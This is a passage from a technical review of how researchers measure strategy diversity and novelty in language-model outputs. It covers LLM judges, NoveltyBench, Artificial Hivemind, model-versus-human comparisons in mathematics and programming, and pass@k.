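Most of these studies validate decisions about single solutions or pairs, but researchers want the number of clusters, and a method can be accurate at one but not the other. The table shows four incorrect ways to cluster eight solutions, which form 28 pairs.

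| True strategies | Clusters found | Pairs classified correctly | Error in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight share one | Seven together, one alone | 21 of 28 | +1 |
| Seven share one, the eighth differs | All eight together | 21 of 28 | −1 |
| Four and four | All eight together | 12 of 28 | −1 |
| Four and four | Two groups of four, with one solution from each swapped | 16 of 28 | 0 |

The top two rows have the same pair accuracy, but one count is too high and the other is too low. The last row has poor pair accuracy but an exactly correct count.

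The rule for building clusters can magnify small errors in judging pairs. Suppose four solutions use one strategy and four use another, and a judge gets each pair right 90% of the time, with independent errors. If one match is enough to join two clusters, a false match among the 16 pairs with different strategies will merge the two groups 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If every member of a cluster must match every other, the judge must get all 12 same-strategy pairs right to keep both groups whole. That happens only 28% of the time (0.9¹²), so the count will usually be too high. Averaging distances, as Fu and colleagues do, makes a single error less damaging. Real errors aren't independent, since an unusual layout can affect all of a solution's comparisons.

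Errors can also make a real difference between two models look smaller. False splits mostly add clusters to a model that uses one strategy, because it has more same-strategy pairs to split. False merges remove clusters from a model that uses several. If one model's writing style causes the judge to make more errors, the results can show a difference that doesn't exist.

Lee and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude, to estimate cov@16, the expected number of strategies among 16 correct solutions, for a base model and four versions trained in different ways. Both judges ranked the base model highest by a large gap, at 2.30 according to GPT-5.2 and 2.13 according to Claude. They disagreed about the smaller differences among the trained versions. The trained version that GPT-5.2 ranked highest, at 1.88, was the one Claude ranked lowest, at 1.71.

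### Can a judge replace a person?

High agreement doesn't settle whether a model can replace an annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that kappa measures agreement within a group, not whether the model represents the group as well as one of its members would. There is also no accepted value of kappa or accuracy at which replacement becomes reasonable.

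Their test needs at least three annotators and a random sample of 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one person at a time and asks whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. Suppose Ana and Ben label a pair "same", Carla labels it "different", and the model answers "same":

- Without Ana, the remaining labels are one "same" and one "different". Ana and the model each match half of them, so they tie. The result is the same without Ben.
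- Without Carla, both remaining labels are "same". The model matches both and Carla matches neither, so the model wins.

For each human annotator, Calderon and colleagues calculate how often the model does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. They then test statistically whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a small allowance for the lower cost of using a model. The model passes if, after a correction for running several tests, it succeeds against at least half the annotators. They tried six models on ten labelled datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them.

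Only Somani's panel is large enough for this test, because three people rated every pair. Lee and colleagues had 17 annotators, but each labelled about nine pairs, and only two people saw any given pair. Fu and colleagues had two annotators.

Passing the test is also easier when people disagree, because the person left out then matches the others poorly. A model might pass the test on long programs because human labels there are noisy. Passing can justify using a model in place of one more annotator of the same kind, but it can't show that the labels are right.

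### What a validation should report

Readers need to know who the annotators were, what definition they and the judge received, and how each was told to treat doubtful cases. The agreement figures should include raw agreement, kappa and the share of pairs with the same strategy, since kappa and precision are hard to interpret without that share. Reporting results by subject would reveal gaps like the one between algebra and geometry, and reporting disputed pairs separately would show whether the judge is useful beyond the easy cases.

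Researchers should also run the judge several times on the same solutions, in different orders, and report how many decisions change. Repeating the analysis with a second judge from another developer can show which conclusions depend on the first judge. If the judge is meant to replace human annotators, at least three people should label every item in the sample so that researchers can run the alternative annotator test.

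The last check should use whole sets of solutions, because the final result is a count. People would sort perhaps 16 solutions per problem into clusters, and the researchers would compare these cluster counts with the judge's, separately for each model. If the judge overcounts by 0.3 for one model and by 0.1 for another, a reported difference of 0.2 could come entirely from the judge's errors.

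## How many strategies do models find, compared with people?

Two large studies from 2026, one in competition mathematics and one in programming, compare the strategies in solutions written by models and by people. People's solutions were more varied in both. The size of the gap depends on what the researchers asked the models to do and which human solutions they used for comparison.

### Competition mathematics

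Yang and colleagues took 80 problems from American school competitions and identified 217 strategies in the solutions people had posted on Art of Problem Solving. They prompted each of four models twice per problem, once for a single solution and once for several distinct strategies. In the second prompt, they explained that different algebra built on the same idea doesn't count as a distinct strategy, but they didn't say how many strategies to give.

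| Model | Correct when asked for one solution | Correct when asked for several | Valid strategies | Human strategies found | New strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 184 | 150 (69%) | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 98% | 151 | 130 (60%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99% | 96% | 152 | 128 (59%) | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 86% | 110 | 100 (46%) | 10 |

When a model gave several strategies, a problem counted as correct if at least one strategy reached the right answer. Even so, Claude failed eight problems that it had solved when asked for one solution, while the reverse happened only once. The other models showed no clear change in accuracy.

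The last column adds up to 89 new strategies, but different models sometimes found the same one, so only 50 are distinct. "New" means the strategy was missing from the human solutions Yang and colleagues had collected. They deliberately included some problems with only one posted solution, and for those even a well-known alternative could count as new.

The results differ by field:

| Field | Human strategies | Share found by each model | Found by the four models together | New strategies |
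|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 68% to 78% | 36 (97%) | 3 |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 40% to 58% | 32 (74%) | 20 |
| Geometry | 53 | 30% to 64% | 38 (72%) | 7 |
| Number theory | 45 | 42% to 69% | 37 (82%) | 4 |
| Probability | 39 | 54% to 79% | 32 (82%) | 16 |

Yang and colleagues report the largest gaps between models and people in geometry and number theory. They count all valid strategies, including new ones. The gap in combinatorics is smaller on that measure because the models produced 20 new strategies there, but the models found about as small a share of the human strategies in combinatorics as in geometry.

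The geometry figures may also somewhat overstate how many strategies models find. One problem asks for the area where two triangles inside a regular hexagon overlap. GPT-5.4 gave one solution that subtracts three corner triangles from a larger triangle, and another that adds three side triangles to a central one. Yang and colleagues coded the subtraction as decomposition into shapes and the addition as a geometric transformation. Their description of a geometric transformation involves mapping the figure to a simpler one, which the addition solution doesn't do.

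A single response can understate how many strategies a model can find. Yang and colleagues ran the prompt for several strategies two more times on 20 of the problems, which had 55 human strategies in total. DeepSeek's total rose from 28 human strategies to 36 and then 38, and GPT's rose from 28 to 34 and then 35. After three runs, the best model (Gemini) had found 39 of the 55 (71%) and the worst (Claude) had found 30 (55%). Counting valid strategies, old and new, separately for each model and adding the four totals gives 144 after one run, 167 after two and 177 after three. The gains shrank, but three runs are too few to show where they would stop.

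Newer models have since replaced all four, so these percentages describe the field in early 2026. The problems and their solutions are public, so the models may have seen some of the strategies in training and might find fewer on unpublished problems.

### Programming contests

An older study of programs found a smaller gap. Lee, Chon and colleagues used contest problems from the APPS collection and had an LLM group correct programs by algorithm. On introductory problems from the contest site AtCoder, a set of 25 correct human programs used about three different algorithms on average, compared with about two for 25 correct model programs.

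The most accurate model in that study was one of the least varied. GPT-4o solved 94% of the AtCoder introductory problems within ten attempts, but its effective number of algorithms was 1.22. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, an open model, solved 88% and had an effective number of 1.55. The effective number for people was 2.08. These models are now old, and the judge was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Jangra and Muresan used DivAlgo to make a much larger comparison. They began with 11,690 contest problems, kept only C++ programs, and dropped problems with fewer than 20 correct programs. For each remaining problem, they reduced a median of 185 human programs to 19, mostly by repeatedly choosing the program furthest from those already chosen. LLM judges then looked for a pair of programs with different algorithms. The test set has 1,000 of the resulting problems.

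Jangra and Muresan had 24 models write 50 programs for each test problem without asking for variety. They kept the correct programs and calculated Vendi scores from their trained code embeddings. Twenty-two of the models are open, and the other two are Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the results don't cover the strongest models available.

They also tested three of the open models with two prompts designed to increase variety. One asked for five solutions in a single response. The other, which they call iterative generation, showed a model its earlier programs and asked for a fundamentally different algorithm, up to five programs in a row. For the best of the three models, Google's Gemma 4 31B, raising the temperature helped much less than either prompt did.

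The percentages below compare sets with equal numbers of model and human programs:

| Model and prompt | Problems | Programs per set, on average | Model score | Human score | Model as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, no request for variety | 945 | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B, no request for variety | 913 | 24.7 | 4.14 | 13.15 | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B, five at once | 907 | 24.4 | 7.45 | 13.01 | 57% |
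| Gemma 4 31B, iterative | 920 | 24.9 | 8.83 | 13.31 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no request for variety | 49 | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

Jangra and Muresan's headline figure for the best prompting is 70.5%, not 66%. It covers only the 412 problems for which both Gemma and people had at least 25 correct programs. This restriction makes the set sizes exactly equal but leaves out problems that Gemma rarely solved.

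These percentages can be misleading, as the 85% for the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B shows. The model solved few problems and produced few correct programs for each, so the researchers compared small sets of programs. A set of eight programs can't score above 8, so people can't outscore the model by nearly as much as they could with larger sets.

The percentages also depend on the diversity score. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was not asked for variety, the average distance between its programs was about 47% of the human figure when measured with embeddings and about 21% when measured with dependency graphs. The 31% from the Vendi score is one of several estimates, and a human score of 13 or 14 does not mean that people used 13 or 14 different algorithms.

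### Did the selection of human programs favour people?

The way problems were selected for DivAlgo probably favored people in this comparison to some extent. Every problem has a pair of human programs that LLM judges rated as different, so problems where people all used the same algorithm had little chance of being included. Jangra and Muresan didn't require anything similar of the models' programs.

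The human programs may introduce a larger bias. The comparison uses a median of 25 human programs per problem, which matches neither the original 185 nor the 19 left after filtering for variety. Jangra and Muresan don't explain how they drew these 25. If they drew them at random, the comparison is reasonable apart from the choice of problems. If they favoured programs that were far apart, the human score is too high and both the 31% and the 70.5% are too low. Repeating the analysis with random human submissions would settle this.

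Lee, Chon and colleagues describe no such filter and found a smaller gap, about three algorithms to two. The filter may not explain the difference, because they also used different models and counted clusters.

### A crowd against one model

Both large studies compare one model with the combined work of many people. Art of Problem Solving collects ideas from a whole community, and 25 accepted programs probably come from nearly as many programmers. A single programmer who solved the same problem 25 times would repeat some algorithms too. Neither study tested individuals this way, so neither shows that a person finds more strategies than a model. Gemini gave 2.3 valid strategies per mathematics problem in a single response, and few contestants may be able to match that.

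Jangra and Muresan tested whether the number of contributors explains the gap between models and people by drawing sets from the combined programs of all 24 models. The Vendi score was 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the most varied single model at matched set sizes and about 14 for people, so pooling closed roughly a quarter of the gap. Gemma alone scored 8.83 with iterative prompting, and pooling three models with prompts for variety raised the score only to 9.53.

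This is decent evidence that the gap doesn't come only from comparing one contributor with many. But 24 models are less independent than 24 programmers. Four developers (Google, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral) made 21 of them, and the models probably learned from much of the same public code. The models also usually favoured whichever of a problem's two reference solutions was more popular among human programmers, with a correlation of about 0.70.

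Lee, Chon and colleagues pooled programs from three models. On introductory problems from the site Codeforces, pooling raised the effective number of algorithms from 1.72 for the best single model to 1.92, compared with 2.31 for people. On AtCoder problems, pooling hardly changed the number.

Pooling made more difference in mathematics, where the prompt had asked each model for several strategies. The four models together found 81% of the human strategies, compared with 69% for Gemini alone. They missed 42 of the 217 human strategies but found 50 new ones, which brought their total to 225, slightly more than people found.

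The crowd comparison also matters because many people use the same few models. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, had 20 student programmers complete tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. On algorithmic tasks, the average distance between different people's solutions was 44.9% lower when they used the assistant. They also produced fewer distinct ideas with it (six compared with nine), but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Variety didn't fall significantly on tasks that involved designing an application.

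The 44.9% figure is uncertain. Only two of the four algorithmic tasks had enough solutions in both conditions to compare. The distances come from embeddings, and the unassisted work included pseudocode and unfinished programs while the assisted work was mostly complete code, so some of the narrowing could be a difference in format.

### What models do when asked

The gap between 31% and 66% for Gemma shows that a model's usual output is a poor guide to the strategies it can use. Jangra and Muresan checked this more directly by taking sets of ten programs and asking whether each set matched both of a problem's reference solutions. They used labels for the programs' broad plan, technique or data structure. The table shows how often Gemma's sets matched both:

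| How the two reference solutions differ | No request for variety | Five at once | Iterative | Told which labels to use | Other human programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad plan | 28% | 50% | 61% | 47% | 70% |
| Technique | 22% | 32% | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Data structure | 10% | 18% | 23% | 16% | 80% |

Jangra and Muresan conclude that the missing strategies are, to some extent, "latent rather than absent". This fits the results for broad plans, where iterative prompting more than doubled the share and brought it fairly close to the human figure. It fits the results for data structures less well, because Gemma remained far behind people with every prompt.

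In the "told which labels to use" condition, the prompt named the strategy. For one problem, one prompt specified a greedy method using running totals, and another specified dynamic programming with a two-dimensional table. The model's programs matched the named strategy 94% of the time when it was one the model already tended to use, but only 35% of the time when it wasn't, up from 15% without instructions.

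One explanation is that the model can't carry out its less preferred strategies. Another is that a few labels don't describe an algorithm in enough detail, so the model may not see how to apply "greedy" to the problem. The model found both broad plans more often with iterative prompting, which gave it no labels, so the results from naming the strategy aren't an upper limit on what it can do.

A model's strategies can also change without a request for variety. Jangra and Muresan cite an experiment by Narula and colleagues, who added irrelevant details such as team names and colour themes to programming prompts. These details could substantially change which algorithms the models used.

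### Do more strategies lead to more correct answers?

A model that uses more strategies doesn't necessarily solve more problems. The test by Lee and colleagues, which compared sets of equal size that followed one, two or four plans, found that it often does. Their results for smaller sets also show how many attempts the extra strategies are worth:

| Model | 16 solutions, one plan | 4 solutions, four plans | 8 solutions, four plans |
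|---|---|---|---|
| **Most common answer is correct** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 45.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.1% | 56.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| **At least one answer is correct** | | | |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.3% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.7% | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 79.7% | 85.3% |

Four solutions with different plans did about as well as 16 with the same plan when the most common answer decided the result. Eight solutions spread over four plans were about as likely to include at least one correct answer as 16 with one plan.

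A simple example shows why this can happen even though the average solution is no better. Suppose a problem has two plans, and a model succeeds 60% of the time with one and never with the other. If it picks a plan at random and uses it for all four attempts, its chance of at least one correct solution is 97% with the good plan (1 − 0.4⁴) and zero with the bad one, or 49% on average. If it tries each plan twice, it is certain to use the good one, and the chance is 84% (1 − 0.4²). In both cases, 30% of solutions are correct on average.

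The benefit was smaller when the model wrote its own plans and another model chose the best of 16 solutions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 74.6% with one plan to 75.8% with four, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

The test also leaves out strategies that are too hard for the model. Lee and colleagues kept a plan only if Qwen3-4B, a small model, reached the correct answer with it at least once in eight attempts. In a separate experiment, they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to give three solutions in one response. One copy learned from examples with three different strategies, and the other from examples with one strategy written in three formats. When asked for one solution, the copies were about equally accurate, at 69.0% and 68.3%.

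On OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, the copy trained on different strategies got an average of 67.6% of its solutions right, compared with 55.5% for the copy trained on formats. The share of problems with at least one correct solution differed much less, at 69.8% and 65.8%. Much of the advantage therefore came from getting more solutions right on problems that both copies could solve. The format training may also have done some harm, since one of its three formats was mostly equations with little explanation. On AIME problems, the copy trained on different strategies was slightly less likely to get at least one solution right, at 56.7% compared with 58.3%.

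The advantage in average accuracy was 11.7 percentage points on problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out several strategies. Lee and colleagues also used a stronger model to find 30 problems with several workable strategies that Qwen3-4B could not carry out. The advantage on those was 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 7.5. That is too few problems to rule out a benefit, but any benefit appears to be much smaller when the model can't carry out the alternatives.

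## How is novelty measured when there is no single right answer?

Most of the strategy counts so far have covered only correct solutions. Researchers can't apply that filter to a riddle, a metaphor or a film recommendation, because no checker can decide which ones are correct. Without that filter, they can end up counting gibberish as variety.

A measure for open-ended tasks therefore has to take account of quality as well as difference. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, combine the two in a score built from a model's own probabilities. In its basic form,

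score = log p(prompt | output) − log p(output | prompt).

An output scores well if the model was unlikely to write it but could still infer the prompt from it. Gibberish tends to score poorly because it gives no clue to the prompt. A bad sonnet can still score well because it is recognisable as a reply to a request for a sonnet.

### Counting outputs that a reader would gain from

A more common approach is to rate quality separately. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, April 2025) is a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that have many acceptable answers. The team wrote 100 of them, in four groups: random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many valid answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing ("Tell me a riddle") and opinions ("What's the best car to get in 2023?"). The other 1,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.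 GPT-4o selected the WildChat prompts that seemed to allow varied answers, and it agreed with human labels on 85% of a sample of 100.

One rule counts two outputs as different only if a person who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Outputs that fail this test are functionally equivalent, such as two stories with the same plot and different character names.

The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this rule. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and kept 100 for testing. It was right on 79% of the test pairs. (An appendix gives 71%, but 79% fits better with the other statistics they report.)

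The benchmark then works as follows:

1. A model answers the same prompt ten times at temperature 1, without seeing its earlier answers.
2. The classifier compares each new output with a random member of every existing class. The output joins the first class it matches, or starts a new class if it matches none.
3. The number of classes is the model's distinct score for that prompt.
4. A reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a text, gives each output a quality score from 1 to 10.
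5. A formula combines novelty and quality into a utility score, in which repeats earn nothing.

The utility score assumes that a reader looks at the outputs in order and asks for another with probability 0.8 each time. Later outputs count for less because the reader may never see them:

utility = (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) × Σ 0.8^(i−1) × (quality of output i if its class is new, otherwise 0).

Suppose a model answers "Tell me a riddle" ten times. Seven outputs are versions of one riddle about an echo, two are about a candle and one is about a map, so the distinct score is 3. If the order is echo, echo, candle, echo, echo, echo, map, echo, candle, echo, only outputs 1, 3 and 7 earn anything. Their weights are 0.224, 0.143 and 0.059. If every riddle has a quality of 8, the utility is 8 × 0.426 = 3.41. The table shows how order and quality change the result:

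| Ten outputs | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Echo, candle and map come first, all quality 8 | 3 | 4.37 |
| The order above, all quality 8 | 3 | 3.41 |
| Seven echoes, two candles, then the map, all quality 8 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Ten echoes, all quality 8 | 1 | 1.79 |
| Ten different riddles, all quality 3 | 10 | 3.00 |

The same ten riddles can score 2.41 or 4.37 depending on chance, so the average over many prompts is more informative than any single result. Ten poor riddles can also score higher than three good ones that appear late. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much the reader values having a choice, and the formula fixes that value in advance.

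### What the benchmark found in 2025

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested 20 models from early 2025 or before. Twelve of them averaged fewer than three distinct outputs in ten. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
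| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The small models were often the most varied. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest distinct score but a lower utility than GPT-4o, because many of its different outputs were poor. Gemma 2 2B had a good distinct score and the highest utility of all 20 models.

To provide a human comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers to the car question named eight different cars, while all five of the GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. The researchers regard their own answers as a rough lower limit on human variety, since they all worked or studied at one institution. That may be true, but they also knew what the benchmark was for, which could have pushed them towards unusual answers. As Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge, this again compares a group of people with a single model.

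When NoveltyBench showed three models their previous answers and asked for a different one, all three gave about as varied answers as humans did. A general instruction to be novel helped only a little. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) uses a similar design throughout, in which a model sees its earlier ideas and must keep adding coherent new ones. This design measures how many ideas a model can produce on request, while NoveltyBench's main test measures what users get if each asks once.

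*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) criticises the NoveltyBench prompts as simple and says they often lead to short outputs with little room for variation. Newer models have since replaced all 20 models the benchmark originally covered, so evidence about recent models has to come from other tests.

### Sameness within and across models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether each model repeats itself and whether different models give the same answers. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then measured the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings.

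In 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's own answers was above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." For each request, the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models came from about eight models on average.

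Those similarities are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers, but random pairs mostly answer different requests and so share no topic. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison using the original answers from 43 of the models. They had Claude Fable 5 sort answers to the same request by their main idea, then measured the similarity between answers with different ideas. The median was 0.70, and 20% of these pairs were above 0.8. When they sorted the answers by clustering the embeddings instead, 32% of the pairs were above 0.8.

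Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

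The count of eight models falls between two extremes. If models never resembled one another, all 50 of the most similar answers would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would come from about 22. A count of eight therefore shows that models clearly overlap but are well short of interchangeable.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two groups in a plot of the answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a model read the answers and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. They treat this as a correction because the remaining answers contain many rarer metaphors rather than forming a second group. The correction is fair, but it makes the answers look more alike than the two groups did.

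It is also unclear how much more varied people would be. People have compared time to a river since at least the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

New answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 12 topics had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, so by this measure the newer models were no more varied than older ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time, but most of the other topics were more varied.

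Embeddings alone can make a gain in ideas look much larger than idea labels support. Rewording the prompt to tell the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank of the pooled embeddings, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which wasn't statistically significant. The idea count is uncertain, though, because the labelling model couldn't assign an idea to roughly two-fifths of the answers to the strongest rewordings.

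### New compared with what?

"Novel" can mean different from a model's own other outputs, different from other models' outputs, or different from everything that came before. For example, a pickpocket metaphor for time is new to someone who has only had river metaphors from a model. Yet it is one of the more common choices across models, and a pickpocket appears in 16.4% of the newer models' metaphors about time. The idea isn't new to the world either, since people have long called procrastination the thief of time.

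NoveltyBench measures how much a model's outputs differ from each other. To measure how much they differ from other models' outputs, researchers need a collection of those models' answers. *GENIE* (2026) scores outputs from 18 models against 3,404 texts from 21 others, most of them earlier versions. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might give ten different answers that every other model also gives, or repeat one answer that no other model gives.

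*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found that novelty was lower when two models working together represented information in similar ways. In the study, 276 pairs of models brainstormed on four tasks adapted from NoveltyBench, and each model then wrote an answer using the combined ideas.

*AlienBench* (November 2026) measures novelty against a fixed reference, typical life on Earth. Models describe alien creatures, and three judges score how far the creatures depart from that reference. Ten models averaged between 3.28 and 6.55, while a sample of people averaged 1.93. This is compatible with the human advantage in NoveltyBench, because eight people might invent eight different animals that all have eyes and four legs, while a model might invent the same strange creature every time. The scores change with the wording of the prompt, so they are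 better for comparing models than for showing that models are more imaginative than people.

It is hardest to show that something is new to the world. One shortcut is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's word sequences that don't occur in a large reference collection. Like other n-gram scores, it mostly measures wording. Saakyan and colleagues (2026) found in *Death of the Novel(ty)* that novelty ratings from an LLM judge matched expert writers' preferences better than an n-gram score did.

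*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) bases its "novelty" score on how far apart in meaning a text's words are. The score is the size of the difference between this value and that of other responses to the same prompt, whether it is higher or lower, so an unusually repetitive text can count as novel.

### Scoring a proof against a dated library

Formal mathematics offers a better record of what came before. Mathlib is a large public library of proofs in Lean, with a complete history of changes. Somani used it for PriorProof, published in July 2026, which scores how unexpected a proof's techniques were at the time someone wrote it. The method has three stages:

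1. **Find what the proof used.** Lean records every earlier result and definition that a proof relies on. A program removes routine items, replaces recent helper results with the older ones behind them, and groups what remains into families of related results.
2. **Estimate what one would have expected.** The program goes back to the library as it stood at the start of that quarter and finds the 32 theorems with the most similar statements. The families their proofs used get higher probabilities. Usage in the wider library contributes a little, so that no family has a probability of zero.
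3. **Add up the surprise.** Each family contributes its weight times the negative logarithm of its probability:

score = Σ wᵢ × (−ln qᵢ).

Suppose a proof uses two families, each with a weight of 1, whose probabilities are 0.10 and 0.05. Its score is 2.30 + 3.00 = 5.30. If another proof replaces the second family with one of probability 0.001, its score is 2.30 + 6.91 = 9.21. A reader can trace the increase to the rarer family, which is harder to do with an LLM judge's verdict.

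Somani scored 248 theorems in topology from the first half of 2024. On the 76 pairs that mathematicians had compared, the scores agreed with the majority 69.7% of the time.

The fixed date keeps later work from making a proof look ordinary in hindsight. But it also means the score measures what is new to Mathlib, which contains only part of mathematics. If someone had first added Furstenberg's 1955 proof that there are infinitely many primes to Mathlib in 2024, its use of topology could have looked novel. The score also misses new definitions and new connections between familiar tools, while a detour through obscure results raises it without adding a useful idea. PriorProof checks for some kinds of redundancy, but the check for redundancy within a proof was inactive in this study because the extracted data lacked the necessary detail.

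### Could a new name or setting count as a new story?

Under the NoveltyBench rule, changing a character's name doesn't make a new story. But when the prompt is "Suggest a name for a dappled-gray filly", the name is the whole answer. GPT-4o's suggestions included "Silver Mist", "Silvermist", "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". Readers might disagree about whether to count these as four names or as variations on two ideas.

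A change of setting is harder to judge. If a detective story moves from Paris to Mars but keeps its plot, a reader who wants a surprising ending gains little from the second version, though someone collecting ideas for a film might gain a lot. Whether the two versions count as different depends on what the reader wants, just as Blass and colleagues argued that whether two algorithms are the same depends on a person's purpose.

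Novelty scores can depend heavily on how finely ideas are compared. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026), models repeatedly proposed changes to an experiment. The models scored between 0.84 and 0.96 when an idea counted as new unless it exactly matched an earlier one. Their scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.48 when the researchers looked only at which variable each idea changed. For example, trying one setting at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 counts as three different ideas under the first method but only one under the second.

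The original NoveltyBench classifier could read only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so it could miss a difference near the end of a long story. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement on the same human labels that can read 8,192 tokens. It classified 78% of test pairs correctly, about the same as the original, and outperformed GPT-4o and another OpenAI model used as judges. However, it sees only the two responses and not the prompt, so it must infer from them whether a name is a minor detail or the answer itself.

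Errors on about a fifth of pairs can distort the counts a lot. If the classifier were wrong 21% of the time on every kind of pair, and its errors were independent, ten equivalent outputs would get an average distinct score of about 2.1 instead of 1, and ten completely different outputs would get about 5.4 instead of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.76 and Llama 3.2 1B's 6.74 lie outside that range, so the real errors must follow a different pattern, and may be rarer on obvious cases. But the example shows why a distinct score of 3 doesn't reliably mean three ideas.

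### Why mathematics needed a separate classifier

Li and colleagues wanted to use a classifier's output as part of a training reward for both mathematics and writing. They trained a separate classifier for mathematics because the NoveltyBench labels cover only tasks without checkable answers.

Asking whether a reader would benefit from a second solution also fits mathematics badly. This rule can miss a new strategy, because a person who wants only the answer gains nothing from a second correct solution. It can also count surface variation as a new strategy, because a student who didn't follow the first solution may gain a lot from the same strategy in clearer words.

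For the new classifier, Li and colleagues collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label whether pairs used different strategies. They then trained an embedding model on those labels, which matched 89% of Llama's labels on 200 other examples. The writing classifier's 78% measures agreement with people instead, so the higher figure doesn't show that the new classifier works better.

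Llama's instructions also set a low threshold for calling solutions different. Llama had to separate solutions that use clearly different methods, such as algebra and geometry, but also solutions that share a general approach and differ meaningfully in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. A judge following these instructions could reasonably separate the two versions of the bijection in the cube-tower problem because their arithmetic differs, while a judge following Lee and colleagues' instructions would merge them.

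## What does success within many attempts measure?

In mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, researchers can have a model attempt a problem hundreds of times and count the successes without deciding which solutions share a strategy. They usually report pass@k, the average chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k is the basis for many claims about a model's reasoning boundary, the set of problems it can solve within a large, stated number of attempts.

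### How to calculate it

Suppose a model solves a problem in a share p of its rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k for that problem = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate of one rollout | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 22.6% | 64.1% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 47.4% | 92.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
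| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 256 attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time adds almost as much to the score as one it always solves.

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n rollouts and count the c correct ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use an estimator that Mark Chen and colleagues applied to computer programs in 2021. Imagine picking k of the n rollouts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In C(n − c, k) of them, every chosen rollout is wrong. The share of choices with at least one correct rollout is therefore

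1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

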